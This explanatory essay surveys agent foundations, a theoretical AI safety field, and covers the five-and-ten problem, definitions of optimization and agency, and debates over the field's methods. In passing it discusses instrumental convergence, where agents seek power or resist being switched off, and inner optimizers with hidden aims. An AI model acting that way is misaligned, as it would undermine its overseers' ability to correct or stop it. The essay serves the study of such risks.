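# Is agent foundations mathematics, science or something else? The field's critics and its defenders

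## What agent foundations is and how the dispute arose

Agent foundations is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. Its researchers want a general theory of agents, which are systems that act to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People and chess programs fit that description at least roughly, as would a future machine more capable than any person, but researchers still dispute how to make it exact. They mainly use mathematics and conceptual analysis and run very few experiments. Critics argue that a field with so little contact with real AI systems cannot help make them safe. Defenders reject that conclusion but disagree with one another about whether the field is mathematics, a science at an early stage, or something else.

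### What the field asks, and why

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) compares the theory the field hopes for with two older ones. Newton's *Principia* let people answer questions about how objects move. The Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a simple abstract machine can carry out any procedure a person could follow step by step, let them work out what computers can and cannot do. Altair, an independent researcher at the time, wanted a mathematical account of agents that would let people answer questions about how agents act and how to build them safely.

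Several of Altair's questions concern optimization, the steering of a system's state into a small region of all the states it could be in. Altair asks whether a ball rolling to the bottom of a hill or a bottle cap keeping water in a bottle is an optimizer, and if not, what it lacks. Altair also asks how to measure the amount of optimization inside a system and how to find out what the system is optimizing for. Other questions are closer to engineering, such as how to tell whether a trained AI system contains an agent, and whether a powerful optimizer could exist whose effects stay inside a limited domain. Some of Altair's colleagues study what an ideal agent should do, while others study which systems count as agents.

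The argument that agent foundations matters for AI safety rests on the claim that people may get only one chance to build a powerful AI system safely. Engineers usually learn from prototypes that fail. Altair argues that if the first serious failure could be the last, AI safety has to rely more on theory than other fields do. Altair wants proofs only as a way of understanding how systems behave, does not hope to prove any AI system safe, and grants that others must keep experimenting with the systems that companies are building anyway.

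Far more researchers work on prosaic alignment than on agent foundations. They try to make AI safe by studying and training the kinds of systems that exist today, above all large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey whose compilers spent about two hours on each entry, covers "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by optimizing its output. Among the assumptions it lists for this approach are that language models do not seem very dangerous and might scale up to general intelligence, that progress will be fairly smooth, and that a trained model does not contain an inner optimizer with aims of its own. Agent foundations researchers would rather not rely on such assumptions. They look for results that are substrate-independent, meaning that they hold whatever the agent is made of, just as a computation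 is the same on silicon or on paper. Such results would still hold if the first dangerous AI systems turned out to be nothing like a language model.

### Agents inside the world they reason about

Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the problem with this. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she wants to change and has no controller. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of all of it. She can alter herself as well as her surroundings, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else. Emmy is an embedded agent, as is every person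 and machine.

AIXI, a model agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, provides a precise theory for Alexei. It treats every computer program $q$ as a possible description of its environment and gives each program a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length, so simpler descriptions count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it is larger and more powerful than any of the environments it deals with. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". They want to understand Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei.

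They sort her difficulties into four overlapping problems. In decision theory, the problem is to define the best action when the agent's choice is itself a fact about the world. Embedded world-models must be small enough to fit inside the agent, so they are never quite true. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning does not cover this case, because it starts with a set of complete hypotheses and rules out the wrong ones. Robust delegation is the problem of building a more intelligent successor that keeps to one's own goals, and people who build such a machine face it as much as Emmy does. Subsystem alignment concerns an agent's parts. An agent that sets up a sub-agent to make money may find that the sub-agent wrecks everything else to make more. A wide enough search for good solutions can also produce such a sub-agent by accident, which is the inner optimizer that iterative alignment assumes will not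 arise.

Demski and Garrabrant foresaw the complaint that nobody could run such models. They imagine a programmer objecting that a theorist's abstract model is too slow to use, and the theorist replying that the model is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people do run. But they concede that the feature that makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it should explain, and they think this is true of AIXI.

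### The five-and-ten problem

A puzzle from the decision-theory part of *Embedded Agency* shows what the research looks like. An agent that values only money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant write a program that reasons about this choice without error and still takes the five.

The puzzle consists of two short programs. The universe, U, returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5, and this number is the agent's payoff. The agent, A, has access to the code of both programs, its own included. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of this form:

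> If A returns 5, then U returns x; and if A returns 10, then U returns y.

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the five if it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten.

Given enough time for the search, the agent always takes the five. This is surprising because the ten pays more, so one would expect the search to find nothing and the agent to take the ten by default.

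The argument relies on the convention in logic that a sentence "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5; and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent's search eventually reaches it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
2. If the agent takes the five, P is true. Its first half holds because U returns 5. Its second half holds because A does not return 10, so that the "if" part is false.
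3. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses nothing beyond the code of the two programs, so the logical system in which the agent searches can reproduce it.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, without any "suppose".
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The fourth move is the surprising one. Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, is usually written $\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$, where $\Box P$ means "P is provable". If a logical system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. A system can therefore prove this guarantee only for sentences it can already prove, though most people would expect any sound system to prove it for every sentence. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's code supplies the guarantee for P, because a proof of P would cause the behaviour that makes P true.

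The agent has proved something true, because it never takes the ten and so every sentence that begins "if A returns 10" is true of it, including the absurd claim that the ten would bring nothing. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of this claim a spurious proof. Even with more time to think, the agent takes the five because it can prove the claim, and it can prove the claim because it takes the five.

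Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the ten their program's default. One possible fix is a fairer program that searches for any proofs about payoffs, starting with the shortest, and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. This program does take the ten in their simple universe, but in a universe that behaves identically and is harder to predict, the shortest proof is again spurious. Another possible fix is to use probabilities instead of proofs, but then an agent certain that it will not take the ten must divide zero by zero to calculate the ten's expected value.

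A designer could also force the agent to try each action at random now and then, so that it learns from experience. This often works, but the agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. For example, a security guard might get away with one random theft, but an employer who is a good judge of character would never hire someone who steals as a matter of policy.

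Demski and Garrabrant use the puzzle to find a gap in formal models of decision-making, not because they fear that future machines will lose five dollars this way. People take the ten without any trouble, so human decision-making must contain something that these models lack. The puzzle shows that the gap lies roughly in the meaning of "what would happen if I did otherwise" for a reasoner that can predict itself. The result came from a few lines of code on paper and an old theorem. A critic can accept every step and still ask what it has to do with a language model, which does not choose its words by searching for proofs about itself.

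### From MIRI's agenda to Altair's essay

The field developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. By its own account, MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013, and it set out the open problems in a technical agenda in 2014. Between 2017 and 2020 it worked mainly on a different, engineering-heavy set of projects. *Embedded Agency* came out during that period, first as a series of online posts in 2018 and then as an article. It presented problems that had looked separate as parts of one subject.

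MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made some of them more pessimistic. Such models also made it harder to justify doing theory without experiments. In 2014 a theorist of general agents had little to experiment on, but by 2023 anyone could question a somewhat agent-like system in plain English, at almost no cost.

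MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy as the organisation's new top priority. At the end of June the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to work independently. MIRI praised the team's record but explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the senior figures who had sponsored it, had come to doubt that such work would yield significant results in time. Demski, who was among those who left, reported that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been without a job for more than a month and had no new funding yet.

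The dispute over what kind of work agent foundations is took its present form on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the field publishes. On 17 August 2025, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025) proposed that the field studies a real phenomenon by almost purely mathematical means, and so doesn't fit the usual picture of either discipline. The most prominent reply, which was longer than the essay, came from an anonymous writer who does not work on AI safety and found it hard to believe that a researcher could see no use for experiments. Other readers defended Altair. In November, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* returned to the question and concluded that the thread had not settled it. As late as March 2026, a comment under a LessWrong post titled "AI for Agent Foundations etc.?" linked to Altair's essay.

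### Who does this work now

Very few people work on agent foundations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists technical AI safety organisations and estimates the number of full-time workers at each. It labels three active groups "agent foundations": Dovetail with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Together they make up eight people out of 604, or a little over one per cent. The same table lists MIRI's research arm with ten people and gives 2024 as the year it closed.

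These figures are rough. The analyst based them on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and called them intuitive guesses. The table omits Demski and probably others who work alone or in groups with a different label. Even if the field were four times as large as the table shows, it would make up only about a twentieth of technical AI safety. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 staff work on iterative alignment, but it used a looser counting method, so the two surveys do not give an exact ratio. A field this small produces few results a year, which makes its record hard for outsiders to judge.

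### How a proof or an experiment exposes an error

Much of the dispute concerns feedback loops, the regular checks by which researchers find out that they are wrong. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms and rules of inference, and as Altair points out, nothing requires the axioms to describe anything real. They check a claim by looking for a counterexample or for a step in the proof that does not follow. For example, the five-and-ten problem refutes the plausible claim that a program which takes the five only if it proves that the five pays better will end up with the ten, and nobody had to build the program to find this out.

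Scientists find errors by testing predictions. They look for a theory, preferably a simple one, that fits existing observations, and then derive from it something that nobody has observed yet. If the measurement comes out differently, that counts against the theory, however elegant its mathematics. An experiment can therefore expose a fault that no proof can, because valid reasoning may start from definitions that fail to describe the thing being studied. Someone could define "agent" badly, prove many correct theorems from that definition, and learn nothing about the machines that matter. According to the anonymous critic, the purpose of experiments is to catch this kind of mistake. But to use an experiment this way, researchers must know which measurement would count against which definition. In agent foundations they often do not, because they have not yet agreed on the definitions.

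A field in that condition is pre-paradigmatic, a term from the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, for a field whose workers do not yet agree on its basic concepts, problems or standards of success. Altair writes that confusion is the normal state in such a field, and that the remedy is to keep a list of examples (the rolling ball, an ideal gas, biological evolution, human beings) and test each proposed definition against them. This check is weaker than a proof or a measurement because it depends on people's sense of the right answer for each example. Researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field also have to supply their own methodology. *A compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations* sets out one researcher's personal philosophy of science for this work, which a chemist usually doesn't need.

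Being pre-paradigmatic is not a flaw in itself. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* groups agent foundations with physics, which began as natural philosophy, and economics, which grew out of moral philosophy. The comparison is somewhat flattering, since it leaves out the philosophical questions that never became sciences. Calling a field pre-paradigmatic also assumes that it will become a science. In a dialogue about chaos theory, Altair and Elizabeth discuss what a paradigm would be for a field that is "more like math than like science". If a paradigm is only a set of methods that people agree will solve their problems, branches of mathematics can have one too.

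So how the field is classified determines which errors its researchers should look for. If agent foundations is mathematics, its theorems need only be correct and well chosen, and the people who apply them can connect them to real AI systems later. If it is a science at an early stage, it must eventually produce predictions, but it lacks experiments now because it is young. Altair argues that it is a distinct kind of inquiry, which must answer to reality but can proceed without new observations. The critics reply that it doesn't work as any of these. The anonymous commenter wrote that agent foundations "doesn't make sense", and that this was why so many essays had failed to explain it.

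## The case that it is a distinct kind of inquiry

In his August 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, Altair admits that people in his field have not communicated its ideas well, and asks readers for help. He then contrasts the field with what he calls the classical models of science and mathematics. In these models, scientists test their theories against new observations, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Mathematicians do, however, have hunches about which theorems are true before they prove them, and partly aesthetic opinions about which theorems matter.

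People who work in either discipline might find these pictures too neat, but Altair's argument needs no more detail than this.

Altair thinks agent foundations studies a scientific subject with mathematical (or "arguably philosophical") methods, and that this can work because agency is substrate-independent. But unlike prime numbers, agents have no settled definition, so researchers must first find one that makes a theorem about agents worth proving. Altair says that researchers are not yet sure which substrate-independent thing they are studying, so they are still looking for the right mathematical objects. He thinks this makes the research harder than the usual kind, but that a good future depends on the research.

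### The argument step by step

Altair does not number his reasons. Put in order, they come to roughly this:

1. Agent foundations is about something real, namely agents, and above all the powerful artificial agents that people may build.
2. What makes something an agent does not depend on its material, so researchers can study agency without examining any particular agent.
3. Nobody can experiment on powerful agents, because they do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for a test.
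4. Present AI models cannot stand in for them, because these models do not show the phenomenon in question.
5. People already know the laws that govern AI systems. They do not know what will follow from those laws.
6. Researchers already have enough information about agents. They lack an understanding of it.
7. Researchers should therefore look for the right mathematical concepts and prove theorems about them, and experiments would not help them do so.
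8. Agent foundations is therefore not mathematics in the classical sense, because its results have to be true of the world, and not science in the classical sense, because it does not advance through new observations.

Altair thinks that in AI people already know the underlying laws, whereas in most sciences they observe a phenomenon and look for the law behind it. Engineers write the learning algorithm themselves, and the mathematics of computation determines what a computer will do with it, but nobody knows how the resulting systems will behave. His example is the fraction of them that would undergo instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as money, computing power or not being switched off. He believes the answers to such questions are already contained in what people know, just as the axioms already settle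 whether an unproved conjecture is true.

Altair does not think this holds for every subject. In chemistry and materials science, he says, researchers need a great deal of new information because everyday observation is compatible with many theories of matter. A person can watch iron rust and wood burn for a lifetime without being able to tell which theory is right. Altair thinks agents are different. He claims that the decades he has lived, together with intensive discussion with other researchers, have given him enough information to work with. He doesn't claim that someone with no experience of the world could work out what agents are just by thinking.

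Altair's comment under *My research agenda in agent foundations* gives some support for the view that the field is a distinct kind of inquiry. People first argued that AI could threaten humanity's existence before neural networks were obviously useful for anything, so those arguments relied on general properties of intelligence and agency. Altair thinks the intuitions behind them are good enough to show that the arguments are correct, but too vague to show how to build a safe system. He wants a formal version of intuitions that people already have, and a laboratory would not be the first place to look for that.

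In the agenda itself, two years before the essay, he was less sure about experiments. He was "unclear" on their role and thought that theories of agent foundations could make predictions. He had nothing against running experiments, but to run one at that stage would not have been honest, because he would have done it only to look scientific. He also wondered where experiment begins. If writing a program and running it counts, does proving something about the behaviour of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, count too? By 2025 he found it hard even to think how an experiment could be relevant to his work, and compared the question with being asked why he had not soldered together a prototype. (Under pressure from critics he later explained that he meant "experiment" in a narrow sense.)

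Altair deliberately writes "I" in the essay to avoid speaking for his colleagues, though his impression is that what he says applies to the whole field. He thinks experiments are useful elsewhere in AI safety, for researchers who ask how to interpret existing models or in what ways those models are dangerous. He describes their work as much more like a standard science, and welcomes it.

### How Altair works and what he hopes to find

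Altair says he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around while he thinks, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He keeps in mind how the ideas might eventually apply to real systems, and this guides his choice of mathematics. The closest he comes to an experiment is searching for papers that already contain one of his ideas, or trying the idea out on other researchers.

The 2023 agenda describes the method in more detail. Altair tries to become less confused about a concept, then explains it to other people, which tends to expose gaps. If he cannot eventually convince them, he takes this as a sign he may still be wrong, even if he no longer feels confused. He also tries to state the concept mathematically, checks whether the formal version gives sensible answers for his list of examples, and derives theorems from it.

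Altair hopes to find exact concepts of a corrigible agent, which lets people correct it or switch it off, and of a powerful optimizer that does not "foom" (the field's slang for rapid, runaway self-improvement). He is "pretty sure" that both concepts pick out real divisions in nature. With the right definitions, he thinks, researchers could prove theorems that would help people build such systems.

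*How theory can help AI safety*, from Dovetail, the small research group Altair leads, describes the kind of theorem the group has in mind. The group expects something more like the results of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, than a calculation of what a given system will do. A programmer who learns that a problem has no reasonably fast exact solution usually settles for an approximate one, without calculating how many seconds the exact one would take. Similarly, a theorem about agents might show that under certain assumptions the probability of some outcome shrinks exponentially towards zero. Another might show that a certain way of training AI systems has some chance of producing corrigible ones, and later work could then establish a lower bound on that chance.

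### Looking for a definition of optimization

Optimization is the first research problem in Altair's agenda, and his *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) shows how he looks for a definition. He begins by observing that people can often see that something non-random is happening before they can say what. For example, a detached observer might watch a person read a manual, drive to a shop and pick up an oddly shaped piece of metal, and some time later see a huge quantity of corn grow nearby. The observer may never realise that the person was mending a tractor, but could still tell from the result that someone was steering events.

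Altair then picks two examples that a definition ought to cover, both set on an imaginary planet covered in fog. In the first, space probes land all over the planet's cratered surface and roll a long way to the bottoms of the craters. In the second, a rocket carries samples from the planet back to Earth. The crater is about as simple as an optimizing system can be, while the rocket is very complex.

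Next he looks for what the two have in common and represents it with existing mathematics. Each is a dynamical system, meaning a set of possible states and a rule that determines how one state leads to the next. In each case one can rank the states by some criterion. For the crater, the lower the probe, the better. For the rocket, every state in which the samples are safely on Earth is better than every state in which they are not. Altair deliberately speaks of a ranking rather than preferences, because preferences would suggest a mind, which a crater lacks. He also avoids using a utility function, which would have to specify how much better one state is than another.

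The last ingredient is a probability for each state, which represents what an observer expected beforehand. Altair can then measure how far up the ranking a state $x$ lies:

$$\text{bits of optimization of } x = -\log_2 P(\text{a state that ranks at least as high as } x)$$

Each additional bit halves the remaining probability. Suppose that someone tosses three fair coins and wants as many heads as possible.

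| Heads | Probability of doing at least this well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7/8 | about 0.19 |
| 0 | 8/8 | 0 |

Three heads are worth three bits, but two heads are worth only one, because half of all outcomes are at least that good. Altair measures optimization over time by subtracting the earlier state's value from the later state's. Going from two heads to three adds two bits, and going from two heads to none loses one. A system that stays where it is scores zero, and one that moves up the ranking scores above zero.

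The number of bits depends on what the observer knew. Someone who sees only fog is surprised that the probes gather in one place, but someone who knows about the crater expects it. Altair accepts that optimization can't always be measured objectively. He is less comfortable that a state in the middle of the ranking has one bit, when intuitively it should have none. He suspects that only differences between states matter, as with voltage.

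A reader of the draft suspected that a solar flare would count as an optimizer, and Altair agreed that it probably would. He wants optimization to be a broad class that includes balls rolling into basins, and he wants to understand it before he turns to agents, the narrower and more dangerous class. He also pointed out a worse problem, which is that one can make any system count as a strong optimizer by ranking its states so that whatever path it followed leads to the top. He considers it solved and refers to another of his drafts for the solution.

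Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists more hard cases. In an ergodic system, trajectories eventually spread out over all the possible states, so in some sense nothing in it can stay optimized. Yet physical systems often follow ergodic laws, and we see things that look like optimization all the time. Dovetail concludes that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory. The bottle cap from Altair's list of examples is harder to deal with. A capped bottle confines the water to a tiny fraction of the places it could otherwise reach, but hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer. Dovetail doesn't solve this problem, and says that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted. An earlier attempt, *The ground of optimization*, worked through biological, computational and physical examples and claimed to resolve a set of difficult cases, but according to Dovetail's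 *Optimization*, researchers still define the word differently.

These examples are real criticism of a definition, made without an experiment, but they leave a researcher more freedom than a failed prediction would. Altair could decide that a solar flare is an optimizer after all, and Dovetail says it tends to "bite the bullet" about simple systems that settle into one state. A physicist can sometimes explain away a difference between the predicted and measured readings, but cannot simply decide that the instrument showed something else.

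### From optimizers to agents

A definition of optimization is only a first step, because it can cover a ball in a crater, which is not dangerous. Dovetail's *Agent* describes an agent as having a boundary, inputs and outputs, a model of the world, a representation of values, and some way to choose actions based on the model and the values. The argument for the world model is intuitive. A dangerous agent would achieve its goals in many different environments, and actions that help in one can do harm in another, so the agent needs some kind of model to find out which environment it is in.

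Researchers have not yet turned this into a theorem. Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, and Altair took up the question with a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, in early 2024. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes a program, called a policy, that takes turns with an environment. The environment sends an observation, the policy updates its memory and sends back an action, and the environment changes in response. Altair placed the policy outside its environment, as AIXI is, because he judged the embedded version much harder.

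If we ran every policy in every one of a large class of environments and discarded those that scored badly, the remaining policies still might not have a world model, values and a way of planning. One of them could be a giant look-up table that pairs every possible sequence of observations with the right next action. It would do as well as a real agent without having a world model or making plans.

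Altair's remedy is to limit the length of a policy's description. The number of possible observation sequences grows exponentially with time, so the table soon exceeds the limit, while a more compact policy that performs equally well can stay within it. Because a ten-line program has limited abilities, he sets the limit high enough to admit at least one true agent. He would like a theorem that gives the minimum amount of agent structure a machine-learning model must have, based on its size, how long it ran and how well it performed.

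Altair cannot state this idea exactly, because "amount of agent structure" has no definition yet, so he says it is not even a conjecture. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

The look-up table supports Altair's case. Nobody could build one big enough to handle a rich environment for long, so no experiment would have found it, but it refutes the simplest version of the claim. The problem also shows how much work remains before there is a definite statement to prove, let alone one to test on a machine.

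### Which premises carry the conclusion

Altair could drop some of his premises without weakening his argument much, including the premise that powerful agents do not exist yet. A reader of the essay pointed out that physicists are still doing science when they work out what will happen to the universe two trillion years from now. So a field can be a science even if what it studies has not happened yet.

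Showing that experiments are impossible also does not show that they are unnecessary. If powerful agents do not exist and present models are no substitute, researchers cannot do the most informative experiments. If they also need new observations, the field is stuck. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the claim that researchers already have enough information, and partly on the claims about substrate-independence and known laws.

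Substrate-independence helps less than it seems to, because people may still need observation to find out what a substrate-independent thing is. Chess is the same game on a wooden board and on a screen, but a visitor who did not know the rules would have to watch some games to learn them. After that, the visitor could solve chess problems just by thinking. Altair himself says that researchers do not yet know which substrate-independent thing they are looking for, so they are more like the visitor who has yet to learn the rules.

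Even complete knowledge of a system's laws may not let anyone derive what follows from them, as Mateusz Bagiński, a member of Altair's 2024 team, argued in a sympathetic comment on *Agent foundations*. Bagiński had at first imagined that researchers would prove something surprising about a class of agents that includes humans, then check it on humans to avoid fooling themselves. Altair's comparison with the theory of computation persuaded Bagiński that theoretical work alone might be enough. But a theory of agents might also resemble the study of complex systems, where people can prove some results and have to simulate or observe the rest. Observation can also show theorists what needs explaining. Bagiński's example is Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate to its body mass, and which Geoffrey West and colleagues derived from the properties of the networks that carry resources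 through the body. Bagiński concluded that the shape of the theory remains "an open a posteriori question", meaning that nobody can settle it by reasoning alone.

Using even a finished theorem requires some observation. In *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, Altair compares several branches of mathematics that describe how things change over time. He treats theorems as tools of the form "insofar as abstraction A fits the situation, B follows", so someone still has to find out whether A fits. Dovetail gives the example of weather forecasting. Theorists worked out the important results of chaos theory mathematically, but showing that it is pointless to forecast the weather a month ahead also requires observations of what kind of system the weather is. Altair could accept this, since he claims only that experiments would not help with what he is doing now, but his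 conclusion then applies better to finding a theory than to using it.

That leaves the claim that researchers already have enough information, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this in advance. Chemists now have a good theory of matter and can see which measurements it took to reach it, so Altair can say that everyday observation was not enough for chemistry. Someone who speculated about the elements before those measurements existed could have felt as confident as he does. A successful theory of agents built from existing knowledge would prove him right, but there isn't one yet. Continued failure would be only weak evidence against him, because researchers may need more time or better mathematics.

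Some things could shift the odds before then. Several different lines of inquiry have arrived at Dovetail's description of an agent, and Dovetail takes this as evidence for it. If capable people with the same ordinary experience of agents kept disagreeing about basic cases such as the bottle cap, that would be evidence against it. It also matters that Altair's experience comes from a life among human beings, who are not the powerful artificial agents he worries about. If people are similar enough to such agents to be informative, then present AI models might be informative too, unless they lack something that people have. Altair thinks they do lack it, but the answer depends on the model and may change from one year to the next.

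Dovetail's *Our research agenda* is more cautious than the essay. It lists as "bets" that mathematical tools can reveal the properties that make an AI system safe or unsafe, without much need to explore existing models, and that people will be able to apply the results to the systems they actually build. "Bet" seems the right word, since a bet can be reasonable without being known to be true. How many people should take it is a separate question. Altair closes the essay with the hope that agent foundations, which now has only a handful of researchers, might one day have as many as there were nuclear physicists or cosmologists.

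### Daniel C's reversal

Daniel C, whose name also appears in Dovetail's *Contributors*, wrote a short reply to *Agent foundations*. Altair had written that people know the laws and are trying to find out which phenomena will occur. Daniel C answered that part of agent foundations is the reverse. People know roughly what will probably occur, which is extreme optimization by a powerful agent, and what they want instead, which is alignment. They are looking for the laws, by which he means the algorithms behind general intelligence, which nobody has invented yet.

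Altair and Daniel C are partly using "law" in different senses. For Altair, the laws are the mathematics of computation and the starting conditions of learning algorithms. Even if people know these, Daniel C can still be right that nobody knows which algorithms would produce a powerful mind, just as someone can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing the factors of a large number. An algorithm that nobody has invented is still a mathematical object whose properties follow from mathematics that people already have.

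But the reversal does cast doubt on the claim that researchers have all the information they need. Many different algorithms might produce a powerful agent, and nobody can deduce from ordinary experience of agents which one people will build first, because that depends on engineering, money and luck. A theorist who wants to predict how the first powerful AI systems will behave therefore needs either a result that covers all the likely algorithms or some information about the ones companies are using.

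A theorist who wants to design a safe system is in a better position, because a designer can choose the algorithm. In the comments on his 2023 agenda, Altair said he wanted to help work out which AIs people should build. But the first line of his argument about laws, where he asks how many AI systems would seek power, reads more like prediction than design. A theory of corrigible agents could be useful for design even if no existing system were corrigible. Engineers who used it would still have to examine the system they had built to check that it matched the theory's definition.

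## The cases that it is mathematics, or science at an early stage

Altair places agent foundations between mathematics and science because he thinks it fits neither. Several other defenders think it fits one or the other. Some regard it as mathematics, or expect it to become mathematics if it succeeds, while others regard it as a science that has not yet reached the stage of measurement. The two groups would therefore give a funder different answers about what would show that the work had failed.

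### Agency as a subject like computability

A short LessWrong post of June 2026 presents the strongest form of the mathematical view. Its author defines agent foundations as an attempt to understand agency a priori (by reasoning from concepts, without new observation) and as the opposite of prosaic alignment. Naming the field does not prove there is anything to find, so the author asks what a sensible person could believe about this attempt and divides the answers into two groups.

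- **(a) The task is well defined.** Understanding agency is then like understanding computability, and success would produce a self-contained network of concepts and proofs. Success could include proofs that some meaningful questions have no solution.
- **(b) The task is ill defined.** The author gives three ways in which this could be so, and allows that there may be more.
  - (b1) The task is meaningless, like a mathematical proof that the Christian God exists.
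  - (b2) The task mixes up parts of other tasks, and anyone who understood those would have no question left. The author imagines someone in the early 1800s looking for a single account of the blue of lapis lazuli, the blue of the sky and the use of blue as a metaphor for death in German Romanticism.
  - (b3) The task makes sense only inside a wider framework. Some researchers define agents within the free energy principle, a theory on which living things act so as to keep a certain measure of surprise low. If they are right to do so, any change in that theory could change what an agent is.

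Answer (a) assumes that the idea of agency has enough content to support a general theory, even without the details specific to people, animals or computer programs. The idea of number does, since there is a rich general theory of numbers, but the idea of a house does not.

The author then rejects as meaningless the middle position that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding, though many readers would find it the most natural answer. The author argues that future textbooks either will or won't contain a self-contained theory of agency. If they do, the theory needs no experiments, just as building physical computers adds nothing to computability theory. If they don't, there is no such field to ground, and researchers should direct their experiments at whatever remains once the confusion has gone.

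*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) takes this kind of middle position. It grants that only theory is general enough to ensure that safety techniques will still work on much more powerful systems. But it argues that nobody can build a theory from nothing, and that theory in the history of science has needed a large base of evidence and constant exchange with practice. It proposes deliberately creating deception and inner optimizers in current models, in a contained setting, and deriving a more general theory from what researchers learn.

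The argument against the middle position works for finished theories, but the demand for grounding is usually about the search for a theory. Theorists may need to study real systems first, just as the visitor has to watch some games before solving chess problems. Agent foundations still has several candidate definitions of an agent or an optimizer, and the choice between them depends partly on which one fits the systems people are worried about.

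The author partly concedes this. "Empirical grounding" could mean finding out which parts of the field are worth pursuing, which the author considers valuable but thinks happens outside agent foundations proper. If the border is drawn there, the field by definition needs no observation. Its researchers may still need observation, because the same few people who prove the theorems currently also have to choose the definitions.

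In a follow-up, the author imagines Alice, who thinks a theory of agency is possible, and Bob, who thinks the field does not really exist. Both agree that the field contains some bunk, and that experiments would make some of it more valuable. Alice sees the bunk as the failed attempts that any pre-paradigmatic field produces, while Bob sees it as an indictment of the field. Neither concludes that the field needs empirical grounding. But most people are less sure than Alice or Bob, and an observation might help them decide between the two views. The author's own example of blue things illustrates this. People learned that blue things have no single explanation by studying minerals and light, and someone who had only analysed the concept of blueness might still be looking for one.

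The division also leaves out theories that are only partly self-contained. In *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, the same author distinguishes several levels at which one can define computation, some of which depend on facts about our universe. A theory of agents might also depend partly on such facts.

A reader of the June post raised a more practical objection. The theory might be valid without experiments, but to solve the alignment problem it has to describe the AI systems that pose the problem. The author agreed that this would be the most satisfying outcome, but thought that some agents might exist that are more powerful than today's and yet simpler in structure. Understanding those might be enough to protect people from the messier ones. Chemists cannot characterise every compound, but they know enough to make simpler materials. Under this approach, the theorist chooses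 which agents to understand but depends on engineers being able and willing to build them.

### Kosoy's programme and its demand for theorems

Vanessa Kosoy presents agent foundations as mathematics in much more detail. She worked for years as an algorithm engineer and by 2023 was an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. She informally describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to make long-term plans. She wants to replace this description with an exact definition and prove what follows from it.

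Her tools come mainly from learning theory, the mathematics of how much a learner can find out from data and how fast. She starts from AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable world and favours the simpler ones, and from the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries to maximise its reward, and then asks what these are missing. On its *Agent foundations* page, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, refers applicants to her agenda and says it looks for people who have proved difficult original theorems and turned vague ideas into exact ones.

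In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy gives several reasons for wanting a mathematical theory. One is that it would let people prove, within a model, that a given AI design is aligned, or at least state a conjecture with strong support. Cryptographers similarly show that a code is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard, so a user has to trust only that assumption and the implementation. A proof doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password, and Kosoy expects that people would likewise have to check the assumptions behind an alignment proof carefully, which might take knowledge of physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. She still prefers such a proof to a long series of plausible steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an assumption.

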